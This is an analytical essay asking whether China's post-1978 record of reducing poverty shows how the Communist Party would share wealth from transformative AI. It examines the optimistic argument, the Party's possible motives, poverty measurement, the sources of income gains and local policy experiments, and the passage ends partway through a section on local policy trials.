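# China's reform-era development record as evidence about how the Party would use transformative AI

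## The question and the optimistic argument

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China without a rival since 1949. Since the end of 1978, when it began to turn from central planning toward markets, the country has also had the largest fall in poverty on record. Some people who write about artificial intelligence infer from this record that a party that spread the gains of industrial growth across more than a billion people would probably spread the gains of advanced AI too. Others answer that the Party needed those people's work, and that sufficiently capable AI would remove that need.

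Both camps have in mind transformative AI, which does not exist yet. The term means AI that can do most economically valuable work and changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, expects a disruption on that scale. When cars replaced carriages, there were soon far more drivers than there had ever been coachmen. Di expects AI, by contrast, to destroy jobs and create few, because robots will build and repair the robots. He suspects that American laboratories are chasing a superintelligence they may never quite reach, but he expects most people's labor to become unnecessary anyway.

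### The Party and the reform era

In this debate "the Party" covers both the organization, which has about 100 million members, and the state it directs. A congress meets every five years and approves a Central Committee of about 200 full members. A Politburo of about two dozen ranks above the Central Committee, and a Standing Committee of seven, led by the general secretary, ranks above the Politburo. The Party has committees inside ministries, courts, universities, state-owned firms and many private ones. Its personnel departments choose important officials, and the armed forces answer to its military commission. Provinces, cities and counties carry out most policy and pay for most of it, often with room to improvise.

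China has no competitive national elections and no court that can overrule the Party. Nobody outside the leadership can compel it to share wealth or to keep sharing it, so any forecast of whether it will share has to be based on what the leaders would have reason to do.

The reform era, the period since December 1978, ran roughly as follows.

- December 1978: two years after Mao Zedong's death, the Central Committee moved the Party's main effort from class struggle to economic growth. Deng Xiaoping became the dominant leader.
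- 1978 to 1984: households replaced the communes' work teams as the unit of farming. A family contracted a plot, delivered a quota, and kept or sold the rest. By 1984 nearly every village had switched.
- 1980: the Party opened special economic zones on the southern coast, Shenzhen among them, with low taxes and lighter rules for foreign investors.
- Mid-1980s to mid-1990s: township and village enterprises, rural factories that local governments mostly owned or sponsored, took on well over 100 million workers.
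- June 1989: the army cleared protesters from central Beijing with live fire, killing hundreds or more.
- 1992 to 1999: the leadership declared a "socialist market economy", and from 1997, as the magazine Asterisk recounts, it held on to strategic state firms and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999.
- December 2001: China joined the World Trade Organization. Exports boomed, and rural migrants staffed the coastal factories.
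- November 2012: Xi Jinping became general secretary. He has concentrated power in his own hands, declared victory over extreme rural poverty in 2021, and revived "common prosperity", the Party's stated goal of narrowing gaps in income and public services.

### What the question asks

If the Party controlled transformative AI, would it share the resulting wealth? It may never have that control. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will keep China from leading such a revolution.

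The question still matters even if they are right. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong forum thread, one commenter points out that people rarely face a choice between advanced AI in the United States and advanced AI in China, and more often face one between AI in the United States alone and AI in both countries, some months apart. If the Party came second, it would still decide what 1.4 billion people received from the technology. The question also assumes that the AI obeys its owners. The thread's opening post grants this for the sake of argument, but many researchers would not.

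Benign use of AI means use that leaves people better off, and it has at least four parts. The first is material sharing, the amount of new wealth that reaches ordinary citizens as money, goods or services. The second is security over time, which is whether they can count on that wealth next year or under the next leader; a payment that one official can cancel is worth less than its face value. The third is freedom, which covers what people may say, read, believe and organize. The fourth is the treatment of foreigners, since a promise of prosperity for the Chinese people does not apply to them. The LessWrong post, written by a citizen of neither power, asks for that reason what life would be like for a non-citizen under each.

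Writers weigh these parts differently. One commenter in the same thread holds that fair distribution matters at least a hundred times as much as American-style free speech. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tentatively expects fairly high average welfare under the Party, but still prefers an American lead. OscarD also warns that the future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights beyond their effect on welfare. Someone can accept every step of the optimistic argument about wealth and still think the outcome bad.

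### The argument in four premises

Assembled from the pieces that different writers supply, the optimistic case runs like this:

1. Living standards rose for nearly everyone in China after 1978.
2. Party policy caused much of the rise.
3. The causes of that policy lay in pragmatism, in the need for performance legitimacy (acceptance of a government because it delivers results, and not because anyone elected it), and in a commitment to common prosperity.
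4. These causes would persist once AI did most of the work.

Therefore the Party would share the wealth from transformative AI widely.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about economic history that can be tested against data on incomes and policies. Premise 3 is harder to check because it concerns leaders' reasons, which they have a strong incentive to describe flatteringly. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A critic can grant that the Party presided over an enormous fall in poverty and caused a good part of it, but still reject the conclusion by arguing that the old policy depended on some condition that an automated economy would lack.

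The items in premise 3 also differ in kind. Pragmatism is a method for reaching whatever goal a government has, so it would serve a leadership that wanted to hoard just as well as one that wanted to share. Only performance legitimacy and common prosperity give a leadership a reason to share.

The word "widely" in the conclusion is also vague. A small payment to every citizen would share the new wealth widely in one sense, even if the Party and its favored firms kept nearly all of it.

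### Who argues this way

The plainest versions of the optimistic argument come from internet forums. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter expects the Party to redistribute more fairly than the American government would, arguing that American productivity gains have gone to the very rich while China has its capitalists "under control". The commenter looks forward to "fully automated luxury communism", a half-joking name for a society in which machines do the work and everybody lives well. But the commenter admits to knowing little about Xi and to assuming that his administration is less corrupt and cares more about its people. In a long reply, another commenter agrees that Xi seems to believe in parts of the socialist dream, citing common prosperity and the poverty campaign, but adds that Xi opposes "welfarism" and might still do so once AI made welfare affordable.

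Joseph_Chu, commenting on OscarD's essay, argues that a party that is at least nominally communist is more likely than company owners to introduce a communism of abundance, given a real chance of success. Under the owners, Joseph_Chu expects everyone else to survive on a basic income paid at the owners' whim. Joseph_Chu also acknowledges that the Party might monopolize the benefits, which would result in the same feudalism with the state in the companies' place. The objection to company owners therefore applies to the Party too, since a Party that owned the AI could also pay people at its whim.

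Simon Chan, who works for the communications firm Edelman, comes closer to an inference from the reform era itself. In the South China Morning Post's *What AI development might look like in China's socialist system*, he describes a social contract in which the state controls productive resources such as energy, telecommunications and rail, while people use them to earn a living and pay taxes in return. He thinks this contract survived the market reforms intact, and that government-sponsored AI laboratories could one day become state-owned firms, with their models as a national resource. Chan leaves open whether a basic income paid for by AI would follow. He is right to, because people's side of the contract is to work and pay taxes, and transformative AI would take away most of the work and, with it, much of the tax.

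Chinese academics have written fuller versions of the optimistic argument, mostly starting from Marxist theory and paying less attention to what happened after 1978. Feng, a law professor at Tsinghua University, made the case to an American audience in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, which the Washington Post published in 2018, according to Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022). He argues that AI in private hands will produce a small class of data billionaires and mass unemployment, and that demand for universal welfare will then push states to nationalize AI. He thinks a planned economy might at last work because AI can process far more information than any planning office could, and that China can lead the way because its system aims to benefit the whole population. His evidence is that the state monitors private giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which do not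 regard themselves as beyond social control. This is a fair point about who controls the companies, but it doesn't address who controls the state.

Other writers are more cautious. Kou (2018), a Fudan University economist, asks in the title of *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* whether communism can be far behind now that AI has arrived, and invites readers to take the essay as economics or as science fiction. Kou sees three ways for people to live once machines do all large-scale production: invent what AI cannot, work in markets too small to be worth serving with AI, or reach Marx's communism, where people work because they want to. Kou says communism requires society to settle first who owns the means of production. Sun (2021), in *智能社会*, likewise argues that AI makes distribution according to need possible, but that private ownership has to end first. Chen (2024), in *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现*, an article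 on AI and common prosperity, is more confident about the sequence. Chen argues that automation strengthens publicly owned firms, their share of the economy rises, and a universal basic income or something like it gradually becomes necessary, justified and feasible.

Yang makes the most detailed of these arguments in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*. Yang first tries to show that capitalist countries cannot fix the inequality AI produces. For example, a government that pays a basic income to millions of unemployed people must raise taxes on firms. The firms respond by automating further, more people lose their jobs, and taxes have to rise again. In China, by contrast, state firms would earn larger profits from AI, and because those firms belong to the whole people, suitable policies could turn the profits into an income for every citizen. Party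 leadership would keep the technology tied to common prosperity. Yang also cites one piece of evidence from the record, the finding by the French economist Thomas Piketty and others that China's large stock of public wealth has moderated the rise in inequality.

This argument is partly right, because a dividend on public capital could continue even if wages disappeared, and a state that already owns the productive assets does not have to tax reluctant owners to pay it. But ownership by the whole people gives no individual citizen the power to demand a payout. Yang also writes that working hours fell in earlier industrial revolutions because workers fought for shorter days, not because capitalists "found their conscience". AI weakens workers by scattering them across short, algorithm-assigned tasks, and Yang accepts that this will happen in China too. Chinese workers would then lose the leverage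 that earlier workers used, and would have only the Party's good intentions to rely on.

Some sympathetic observers take the argument no further. A writer for the China-Britain Business Council's magazine says that state control of AI-driven production could "in theory" spread the benefits more equitably. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026), Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, reports on a revival among Chinese Marxist economists. They believe that a state that doesn't need to make a profit can automate fully and distribute the output as very cheap goods. Varoufakis asks whether the state would then wither away, as Marxist theory predicts, or whether a parasitic elite would use AI to enrich itself.

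### Three motives for sharing

His question turns on why the leaders shared in the past. Three motives could explain it, and they probably mixed.

One possible motive is concern for welfare, meaning that leaders wanted people to live better for those people's own sake. They could have drawn this concern from Confucianism or communism. Writing for Georgetown University's Berkley Center, a *Just Hierarchy* co-author notes that both advocate freedom from material need, and that the communist ideal has machines doing the socially necessary labor. A second motive is the need for consent. Discontented people can strike, protest or quietly stop cooperating, and rising incomes keep them from doing so. The third is the need for labor, since people who are healthy, schooled and allowed to keep part of what they earn produce more, and the state lives on what they produce. The labor-dependence thesis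 holds that this last motive was decisive.

The motives give different forecasts, and the forecasts change again when AI can do the work of the security forces.

| Motive | AI replaces workers | AI also replaces police and soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for welfare | Sharing continues and may grow, since there is more to share | Sharing continues |
| Need for consent | Sharing continues, directed at people who could cause trouble | Sharing shrinks to whatever costs less than suppression |
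| Need for labor | Sharing ends for people whose work AI can do | Police and soldiers lose their claim as well |

Di calls the middle row "distribution according to disruption." The phrase changes one character of the Chinese slogan for distribution according to need, which Marxists expected abundance to bring. Di predicts that the groups that most alarm the ruling class will get the largest subsidies and privileges, and he thinks various groups may come to plan around this. On his account, payments would continue after work ended, but quiet and scattered people would do badly. He also suggests that most people's main contribution would then be consumption, which gives a ruler little reason to pay them, because the ruler would be supplying the goods.

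Rulers have always needed police and soldiers to carry out repression, and police and soldiers can refuse. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Machines would remove that risk. OscarD imagines tiny drones that could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, and suggests that leaders whom everyone knew to be impossible to remove might tolerate more dissent because they would have less to fear from it. OscarD is far from confident about this, since entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control. But if machines did make leaders impossible to remove, those leaders would also no longer need to share wealth to keep people from turning against them.

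An optimist can reasonably reply that in an economy many times richer than today's, a comfortable income for every citizen might take only a small fraction of output, so leaders with even a mild concern for welfare could be willing to pay for it. How much concern they would need depends on what else they wanted to do with the money.

AI may well take over most civilian work before anyone trusts it with policing. In that interval, a great many people would be idle, the soldiers would still be human, and the Party would need public consent most. A generous program at that stage would fit a caring leadership and a frightened one equally well, so citizens could learn little from it about what they would receive later.

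The past record has much the same problem. For most of the reform era, the Party simultaneously needed workers, feared unrest and professed a commitment to common prosperity, so the overall rise in incomes doesn't show which motive produced it. Cases where one motive was missing are more informative. One example is the state workers who lost their jobs in the late 1990s. Their employers no longer needed their labor, but the leadership still had reason to fear their protests.

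## How far poverty fell and what caused the fall

Premise 1 is that living standards rose for nearly everyone in China after 1978. Economists usually test it by counting the people below a poverty line, and the count depends heavily on where they draw the line.

### The record at several poverty lines

A poverty line is the amount of money per person, per day or year, below which a household counts as poor. To apply one line in many countries, economists convert local money at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which a sum buys about the same goods everywhere. Someone in China living on $2 a day at PPP can buy roughly what $2 would buy in the United States.

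China's official poverty lines cover only the countryside, because officials have long regarded poverty as a rural problem. The 1978 standard was 206 yuan a year in 1985 prices, or $0.98 a day at 2011 PPP. The government raised the line to $1.30 a day with its 2008 standard and to about $2.30 a day (2,300 yuan a year in 2010 prices) with its 2010 standard.

The most quoted figures apply the 2010 poverty standard to earlier decades too. By this standard, 97.5 percent of rural people (770 million) were poor in 1978 and 0.6 percent (5.5 million) in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022). *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* (Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov 2021) reports that 30.7 percent of rural people were poor in 1978 by the older 1978 standard. About two-thirds of rural people were therefore poor that year by today's official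 definition but not by the one the government later used for the period.

The World Bank's extreme poverty line, which also covers cities, was $1.90 a day for years. By that measure, 88.1 percent of Chinese people were poor in 1981 and 0.3 percent in 2018. The number of poor people in China fell by nearly 800 million, almost three-quarters of the worldwide fall.

The World Bank sets its poverty lines by grouping countries by income and taking the median national poverty line in each group. In June 2025, using new price data and new national lines, it raised the extreme-poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day and the line for upper-middle-income countries, China's group, from $6.85 to $8.30. According to the World Bank's *China* page, which uses the new prices, extreme poverty in the country ended in 2020, but 15.2 percent of the population, more than 200 million people, lived below the $8.30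 line in 2024.

| Line, per person per day | Population covered | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 standard, $0.98 (2011 PPP) | Rural | 30.7% (1978) | 7.1% (1995) |
| 2010 standard, $2.30 (2011 PPP) | Rural | 97.5% (1978) | 0.6% (2019) |
| $1.90 (2011 PPP) | Whole country | 88.1% (1981) | 0.3% (2018) |
| $6.85 (2017 PPP) | Whole country | | 24.7% (2019) |
| $8.30 (2021 PPP) | Whole country | | 15.2% (2024) |

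The World Bank (2025) considers higher poverty lines more relevant for middle-income countries, where few people are still extremely poor. Some experts want Beijing to adopt a higher line. In Semafor's *Experts call for China to shift poverty metrics* (March 2026), a UN economist says China is "clearly falling short" by that measure. Semafor puts the share of China's population below the higher line at almost a fifth, perhaps using an estimate for an earlier year.

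The poverty rate can fall to zero while people with higher incomes become poorer, so the claim that "nearly everyone" benefited needs separate evidence. Lugo and colleagues found that consumption grew by an average of more than 4 percent a year at every percentile, from the poorest to the richest, over four decades. But the people in each percentile change over time. A steelworker who lost his job in 1998 could drop from the middle to the bottom while consumption rose at both levels, and the averages would miss his loss. Health also improved between 1978 and 2019, with life expectancy rising from 66 years to 77 and infant deaths falling from 52 per thousand births to 6.8. Premise 1 is about as secure as a claim about material living standards can be.

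### Disputes over the measurement

Outside researchers have limited means of checking the official numbers. China's statistics bureau gives the World Bank averages for each twentieth of the urban and rural populations, and the Bank estimates poverty rates from those. The Bank also produced *Four Decades* with China's Ministry of Finance and a research center under the State Council, the country's cabinet. However, the serious disputes are mostly about which poverty line and prices to use, and less about whether somebody invented the data.

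Shaohua Chen and Martin Ravallion, who both spent years measuring poverty at the World Bank, question the use of one fixed line for forty years. As countries get richer, people's idea of a decent minimum rises, and governments raise their poverty lines. Chen and Ravallion therefore used a line that rises with average income, though less than one for one. Lugo and colleagues report that the poverty rate falls much more slowly on this line, from 24 percent in 1985 to 20 percent in 2000 and 16 percent in 2013, a drop of only a third in 28 years. This doesn't contradict the official series, because someone counted as poor in 2013 by the rising line could be far better off than someone who wasn't counted as poor in 1985. But the slower fall matters for forecasting how widely new wealth would be shared, because a person can cross a fixed line while receiving a very small part of that wealth.

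*Capitalist Reforms and Extreme Poverty in China* (2023), by Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel, counts people as extremely poor if they could not afford a basket of basic necessities at local prices. PPP rates, by contrast, average the prices of everything people buy, including much that poor families never buy, so they can mislead when food and shelter are unusually cheap. By the paper's measure, an average of only 5.6 percent of Chinese people were extremely poor from 1981 to 1990, when much of the socialist system of provision still operated. The rate rose to a peak of 68 percent during the market reforms of the 1990s, as essentials became more expensive.

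If that were right, the reform era would begin with a disaster for the poor. The figure for the 1980s is hard to interpret because families needed ration coupons as well as money to buy some foods, and a low price helps little if a family cannot buy more at that price. The peak in the 1990s is hard to interpret because most Chinese people still lived in the countryside and sold food as well as eating it. Between 1978 and 1995, the prices farmers received for their produce rose by 428 percent, according to the World Bank, while the prices of industrial goods in rural shops rose by 175 percent. A rise in food prices that hurt a family in Shanghai could raise the income of a family growing rice. Household surveys also show that real earnings per farm worker rose by about 8 percent a year between 1988 and 1995.

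The basic-needs estimate corrects the common misreading that the 88 percent who were poor in 1981 were all starving. A measure based on money income can easily miss what communes and urban employers provided directly. With an average life expectancy of 66, China was meeting some basic needs unusually well for its income.

The best-known challenge to the claim that China had ended poverty came from Li Keqiang, then premier. In May 2020 he told reporters that 600 million people had incomes of about 1,000 yuan a month, too little to rent a room in a medium-sized city. Many listeners concluded that the claim was false. The statistics bureau later explained that Li's figure was the average income per person, including children and the elderly, in the poorest 40 percent of households. That comes to about 12,000 yuan a year, roughly three times the official poverty line (the 2010 standard at 2020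 prices). Li's figure and the official claim can both be correct, and together they show roughly how low the official line is.

### Growth, and how evenly China shared it

A poverty rate can fall because average income grows or because poorer people get a larger share of it. Lugo and colleagues separated the two by calculating how poverty would have changed if average income had grown as it did but everyone's share had stayed the same. Growth explains slightly more than the entire fall up to 2010, because the poor were losing share for much of that time. If the distribution had not changed between 1990 and 2010, poverty would have fallen by another 6 percentage points. In Brazil, by contrast, changes in distribution contributed 7.1 points of the 15.5-point fall in poverty between 2001 and 2009.

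China's output per person grew by 8.2 percent a year from 1978 to 2020, fast enough to double about every nine years. Several countries have matched that rate for a decade or two, but very few have come close to it for four decades.

Economists often compare how well countries turn growth into lower poverty by using the semi-elasticity of poverty, which is the number of percentage points by which the poverty rate changes when output per person grows by 1 percent. The ordinary elasticity, which measures the percentage change in the poverty rate, overstates the performance of countries with few poor people left, since a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent counts as much as a fall from 80 to 40. China's elasticity went from −0.31 in 1978–1990 to −5.64 in 2013–2019, as though growth had become eighteen times better at reducing poverty, while its semi-elasticity weakened from −0.27 to −0.21.

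From 1978 to 2019, a year of 10 percent growth cut China's rural poverty rate by about three percentage points (a semi-elasticity of −0.28). The World Bank calls that effect fairly high but finds significantly larger ones in Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. It concludes that China was exceptional for its growth rather than for how much poverty fell with each point of growth.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to China. A poverty rate cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a country that keeps growing after nearly everyone has crossed the poverty line will show a modest average reduction per point of growth. China's rural rate fell by 97 points while output per person grew by about 8.4 percent a year for 41 years. With that much growth, even eliminating poverty completely could not have produced a semi-elasticity much above 0.28. But China's figure was no better between 1978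 and 1990, when hundreds of millions of people were still poor, so this limit can't be the whole explanation.

The rate at which growth reduced poverty is the closest thing in these data to a measure of how widely the gains were shared. If the Party had taken unusual care to direct gains to the poor, we would expect each percentage point of growth to have helped them more in China than elsewhere. Mostly it did not, and the poor gained as much as they did because the economy grew so much.

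Inequality followed the same pattern. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything. At a Gini of 49, the incomes of two randomly chosen people differ on average by 98 percent of the average income. China's index rose from 30.0 in the mid-1980s to 49.1 in 2008, a level more typical of the most unequal countries in Latin America. It fell to 46.2 by 2015 and had barely changed by 2019, when it was 46.5. The World Bank's Gini for consumption was lower, at 38.5 in 2016. Richer households save a larger share of their income, so consumption is less unequal than income.

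Much of the rise in inequality came from uneven growth across the country. The government opened the coast to trade and foreign investment first, and by 1999 output per person in the eastern region was twice that of the rest of the country. City incomes also rose faster than village incomes. Deng defended letting some people get rich first, arguing that they could later help the others, and inequality may have encouraged investment. The World Bank's researchers do not claim that China could have grown as fast without the inequality.

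Economists disagree about the fall in inequality after 2008. One group, led by Ravi Kanbur, credits investment in the western provinces, the abolition of farm taxes, new rural welfare programs and higher minimum wages. Labor markets probably helped too. The gap between urban and rural wages narrowed from about 2007, which the World Bank takes as a sign that the countryside was running out of surplus workers. Ravallion and Chen accept that policy drove the improvement, but conclude that inequality could rise past its earlier peak if policy changed. Poorer households' consumption grew faster than richer households' after 2010, which is some evidence that the gains were shared deliberately, but it covers only the last decade of a forty-year record.

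### Schooling, demography and the neighbors

Premise 2 gives much of the credit to Party policy. Some of the causes were already in place when the reform era began.

China's population in 1978 was remarkably healthy and educated for such a poor country. Infant mortality was less than half the average for countries at its income level. Primary schools enrolled 96 percent of children, and about half of older children were in secondary school. In 1949, by contrast, only 7 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had completed primary school. Public investment in irrigation and high-yield rice during the 1960s and 1970s also began to produce results once farmers had a reason to use them. The Party was responsible for these investments too, so they belong on its record, but an account that starts in 1978 credits the reforms with the work of teachers and clinics in earlier decades.

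Optimists could make more of this than most do. The Party funded village schools and basic medicine when it was more doctrinaire and long before it had much growth to share. But a government that wanted productive farmers and workers would have done the same.

Falling birth rates helped reduce poverty throughout the period. The average number of births per woman fell from 6.4 in 1965 to 2.9 in 1978, before the one-child policy, and kept falling afterwards. Girls' schooling and lower infant mortality contributed to the decline, as did family planning campaigns that became coercive. With fewer births, each working adult in a village household had fewer people to support. The number of dependents for every 100 people of working age fell from 62 in 1982 to about 34 in 2010, then rose to 46 by 2020 because the population was aging.

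Other East Asian economies had already grown rich in a similar way. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland after the Second World War, taught nearly all their children to read, and built export industries. Both were anti-communist dictatorships for much of their rapid growth and began to democratize in the late 1980s. Japan grew quickly as a democracy, Hong Kong as a British colony, and Singapore under a dominant party that held elections. The World Bank attributes part of China's speed to catching up with these neighbors, and notes that China's main policies resembled theirs: schooling, exports, public infrastructure and stable public finances.

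So East Asian countries did not need a Communist party to achieve rapid growth that reached most people. This does not make the Party's decisions unimportant, since most poor countries in the 1970s failed to grow like Taiwan, whatever kind of government they had. China also grew faster than other large reformers. Between 1995 and 2018, output per person grew by 7.8 percent a year in China, 5.4 percent in Vietnam, which also has a ruling Communist party, and 5.0 percent in India. But the record of China's East Asian neighbors weakens the case that the Party was especially generous, because governments with quite different beliefs also achieved broad gains when they had a similar economic strategy and needed a similar labor force.

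### Credit for undoing earlier policies

The Party's reforms after 1978 consisted partly of ending its own policies that had kept people poor. After 1949 it had given land to more than 300 million landless peasants, but from 1953 it took the land into collectives, whose members received equal pay however much they worked. Farm productivity stagnated and food shortages were common. The Great Leap Forward, a forced industrialization drive that caused a famine around 1960, killed tens of millions of people. The state also paid farmers low fixed prices for their crops and kept most of them out of the cities.

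The reforms removed these barriers one after another, beginning with the switch to household farming. Between 1978 and 1984, grain output rose by about a third and agriculture's real value added rose by about half. Economists estimate that household farming accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the growth in farm output in those years. Higher crop prices, fertilizer and better seeds contributed much of the rest.

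The government took longer to let people move. Rural migrants in the 1980s had to deal with food coupons tied to their place of residence and with hukou, the household registration system that ties public services to a person's place of origin. From 1998 the government relaxed hukou, except in the largest cities. Lugo and colleagues calculate that migration from the countryside to cities directly accounted for 16 percent of the national fall in poverty between 1996 and 2002 and 24 percent between 2002 and 2018. Those figures exclude the money migrants sent home. Farmers also paid special taxes until 2006, nearly three decades into the reform era.

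How much credit the Party deserves for the fall in poverty depends on the alternative. It deserves enormous credit if the alternative was another forty years of communes, because its leaders had the power to keep them and gave them up. Compared with the path Taiwan took, though, the reforms partly made up for time that the Party itself had lost. A fair judgment uses both comparisons. Abandoning a failed policy is valuable, and many governments never manage it, but the size of the rebound also reflects the damage done earlier.

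The causal evidence is better for some anti-poverty programs than for growth as a whole. Lingsheng Meng studied a national plan that gave poor counties extra support from 1994 to 2000. By comparing otherwise similar counties just above and below the cutoff for support, Meng estimated that the plan raised rural incomes in the chosen counties by about 38 percent. Albert Park and colleagues found only modest gains from an earlier program, which also sent money to places that were not poor. Samuel Freije-Rodriguez and Fuchang Zhao found a statistically significant but relatively small effect from the much larger spending after 2011.

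Premise 2 is true, but mostly because Party policy allowed people to work for themselves, trade, move and find better jobs. A government that lets farmers keep their surplus gives up some control but gets a bigger economy to tax, whereas a pension or a basic income costs it money every year.

### Where poor families' new income came from

Lugo and colleagues estimated how much each kind of income contributed to the fall in rural poverty. They used the Chinese Household Income Project, a survey series run from Beijing Normal University, with rounds in 1988, 1995, 2002, 2007, 2013 and 2018. The project's households are a subsample of those in the official survey, and the statistics bureau has supplied the project's income totals since 2007, so its data are only partly independent of the government's.

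The method starts from an identity that holds for every household:

Income per member = (adults ÷ members) × (labor income per adult + transfers per adult + property income per adult)

A household is poor if the result is below the poverty line. Labor income is divided into earnings from farming, industry and services, which makes six components, including the share of adults. Anyone aged 14 or over counts as an adult, including people past retirement age, because many old people in the villages still work. Transfers include pensions, social assistance and remittances, the money that relatives working elsewhere send home.

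The researchers take the incomes from one survey round, replace one component with its value from the next round, and recalculate the poverty rate, repeating this until they have replaced every component. How much of the change in poverty they attribute to each component depends on the order of replacement. A method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solves this by averaging the results over every possible order.

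Imagine a village of five single-person households and a poverty line of 100. There are only two components, labor income and transfers.

| Household | Labor income, before → after | Transfers, before → after | Total, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 120 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 120 |
| B | 70 → 110 | 10 → 10 | 80 → 120 |
| C | 60 → 80 | 10 → 30 | 70 → 110 |
| D | 40 → 40 | 20 → 70 | 60 → 110 |
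| E | 30 → 30 | 10 → 40 | 40 → 70 |

Everyone is poor at the start and only E is poor at the end, so the poverty rate falls 80 points, from 100 to 20 percent. If labor income changes first, it lifts A and B out of poverty and accounts for 40 points, and transfers then lift C and D, for the other 40. If transfers change first, they lift only D, for 20 points, and labor income then lifts A, B and C, for 60. The results differ because C needs both increases, so C's 20 points are credited to whichever comes second. Averaging the two orders attributes 50 points to labor income and 30 to transfers. Six components can be averaged the same way, over 720 orders.

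Applied to the Chinese surveys at the 2010 standard, the calculation gives these results.

| Period | Rural poverty in the survey | Main contributors to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 61% to 40% | Labor income, mainly higher earnings per farm worker; the rising share of adults added 7 points |
| 1995–2002 | 40% to 26% | Labor income, about half the fall, from industry and services |
| 2002–2007 | 31% to 14% | Labor income from industry and services; the share of adults contributed about a third |
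| 2007–2013 | Down 4.6 points | Transfers, both private and public; the share of adults added 2 points |
| 2013–2018 | Down from under 10% | Transfers, mainly public, almost half; the share of adults, about half |

(Lugo and colleagues give two rates for 2002, 26 percent in the comparison with 1995 and 31 percent in the comparison with 2007.)

The source of labor income shifted from farming toward industry and services. In the first period, more than four in five rural workers still farmed, and higher farm earnings accounted for most of the fall in poverty. In the second, farm earnings stalled while pay in rural industry rose by more than 15 percent a year. After China joined the World Trade Organization, the poorest two-fifths of rural households saw their share of workers in industry rise by more than 10 percentage points in five years, and their earnings in services grew by about 15 percent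 a year.

Published accounts disagree about when labor income stopped being the largest contributor to the fall in poverty. A chart title in the paper by Lugo and colleagues dates the change to 2013, while the World Bank's synthesis report says labor income was the largest contributor from 1988 to 2007. The results for each phase support 2007, because transfers were already the main contributor between 2007 and 2013, and in the adjusted figures labor income slightly offset the fall.

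Lugo and colleagues needed to adjust the figures because the official survey changed its definition of a household in 2013. Under the old definition, the wages of a son who spent most of the year at a factory in Shenzhen counted as his village family's labor income. Under the new one, he no longer belongs to the household, and only the money he sends home counts, as a transfer. The recorded share of transfers in rural income jumped from 7.6 percent in 2012 to 17.5 percent in 2013, too fast to reflect a real change. The researchers therefore reclassified long-absent migrants in the 2007 data in the same way, which affected 16.8 percent of household members. Transfers came out ahead with or without this correction.

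Even with consistent definitions, remittances are wages that somebody earned. A separate study by Shi Li and colleagues found that 24.7 percent of rural people would have been poor in 2013 without any transfers. Money from relatives lowered the rate by about 12 points, to 12.7 percent, and pensions, social assistance and other public payments lowered it by about 4 more, to 8.4 percent. The study added private transfers first instead of averaging over different orders, as Shapley's method does, but the gap between private and public transfers is wide.

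State transfers became the leading source of income gains for the rural poor only after 2013. From 2013 to 2018, during a campaign to find and help the remaining poor, transfers rose from 10 to 20 percent of income in the poorest fifth of rural households, while the share of those households that received money from relatives fell from about half to just over a quarter. By the 2010 standard, 770 million rural people were poor in 1978 and 82 million still were in 2013, so transfers were the leading source for roughly the last tenth of the people who left poverty. Many of them lived in remote western and central areas with few jobs.

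Lugo and colleagues describe the decomposition as accounting and do not claim that it proves cause. If the government builds a road and a farmer can sell vegetables in town for the first time, the calculation records higher labor income and nothing for the road. It can also miss the effects of public transfers. One study found that after the government introduced rural pensions, some recipients' grown children left to take jobs off the farm, so a grandmother's pension could lead to income that the data record as a remittance from her son. The decomposition also cannot show what the Party would have done for these families if their labor income had not grown.

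The result also depends on the poverty line used. By the time transfers became the main cause of the decline, only the poorest villagers were still below the 2010 standard, and they were the least able to benefit from a growing job market. Under the $5.50-a-day line that the World Bank then used for upper-middle-income countries, labor income still accounted for almost a third of the fall in rural poverty between 2007 and 2018. Most people below that line in 2018 were of working age and had at least a secondary education.

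## Pragmatic policymaking and local experiments

Pragmatism, the first cause in premise 3, is a readiness to change methods when results are poor, whatever the goal. In 1962 Deng defended household farming with the proverb that a cat's color does not matter as long as it catches mice. The proverb is about how to reach a goal that everyone already shares.

Scholars disagree about the Party's aims. Xu (2025), an economist at Stanford, argues that Party leaders meant the reforms to protect the totalitarian system without departing from its core principles, and that the reforms unintentionally strengthened private business and civil society. On this reading, higher incomes were a means of keeping power, though leaders who cared about welfare for its own sake could have adopted the same reforms.

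### From one village to the whole country

Officials call their usual procedure moving "from point to surface." The Party first used it in the 1940s, when it lacked the capacity to carry out land reform everywhere at once, and Deng and his colleague Chen Yun made it a standard part of policymaking in the 1980s and 1990s. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, and Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, describe the steps:

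1. A city or county tries something new, or a ministry in Beijing proposes a trial.
2. If the idea came from below and Beijing notices it, the central government can veto it, make it national at once or turn it into a formal trial. For a formal trial, the ministry in charge publishes guidelines and usually picks provinces, which then pick cities or counties. About 40 percent of trials take at least some volunteers.
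3. Each site writes its own plan. A trial often has several rounds and lasts a little over two years on average.
4. Some successful sites become "demonstration zones," and Beijing urges other places to learn from them.
5. A central document makes the policy national. Beijing seldom cancels a failed trial; the policy just stops spreading.

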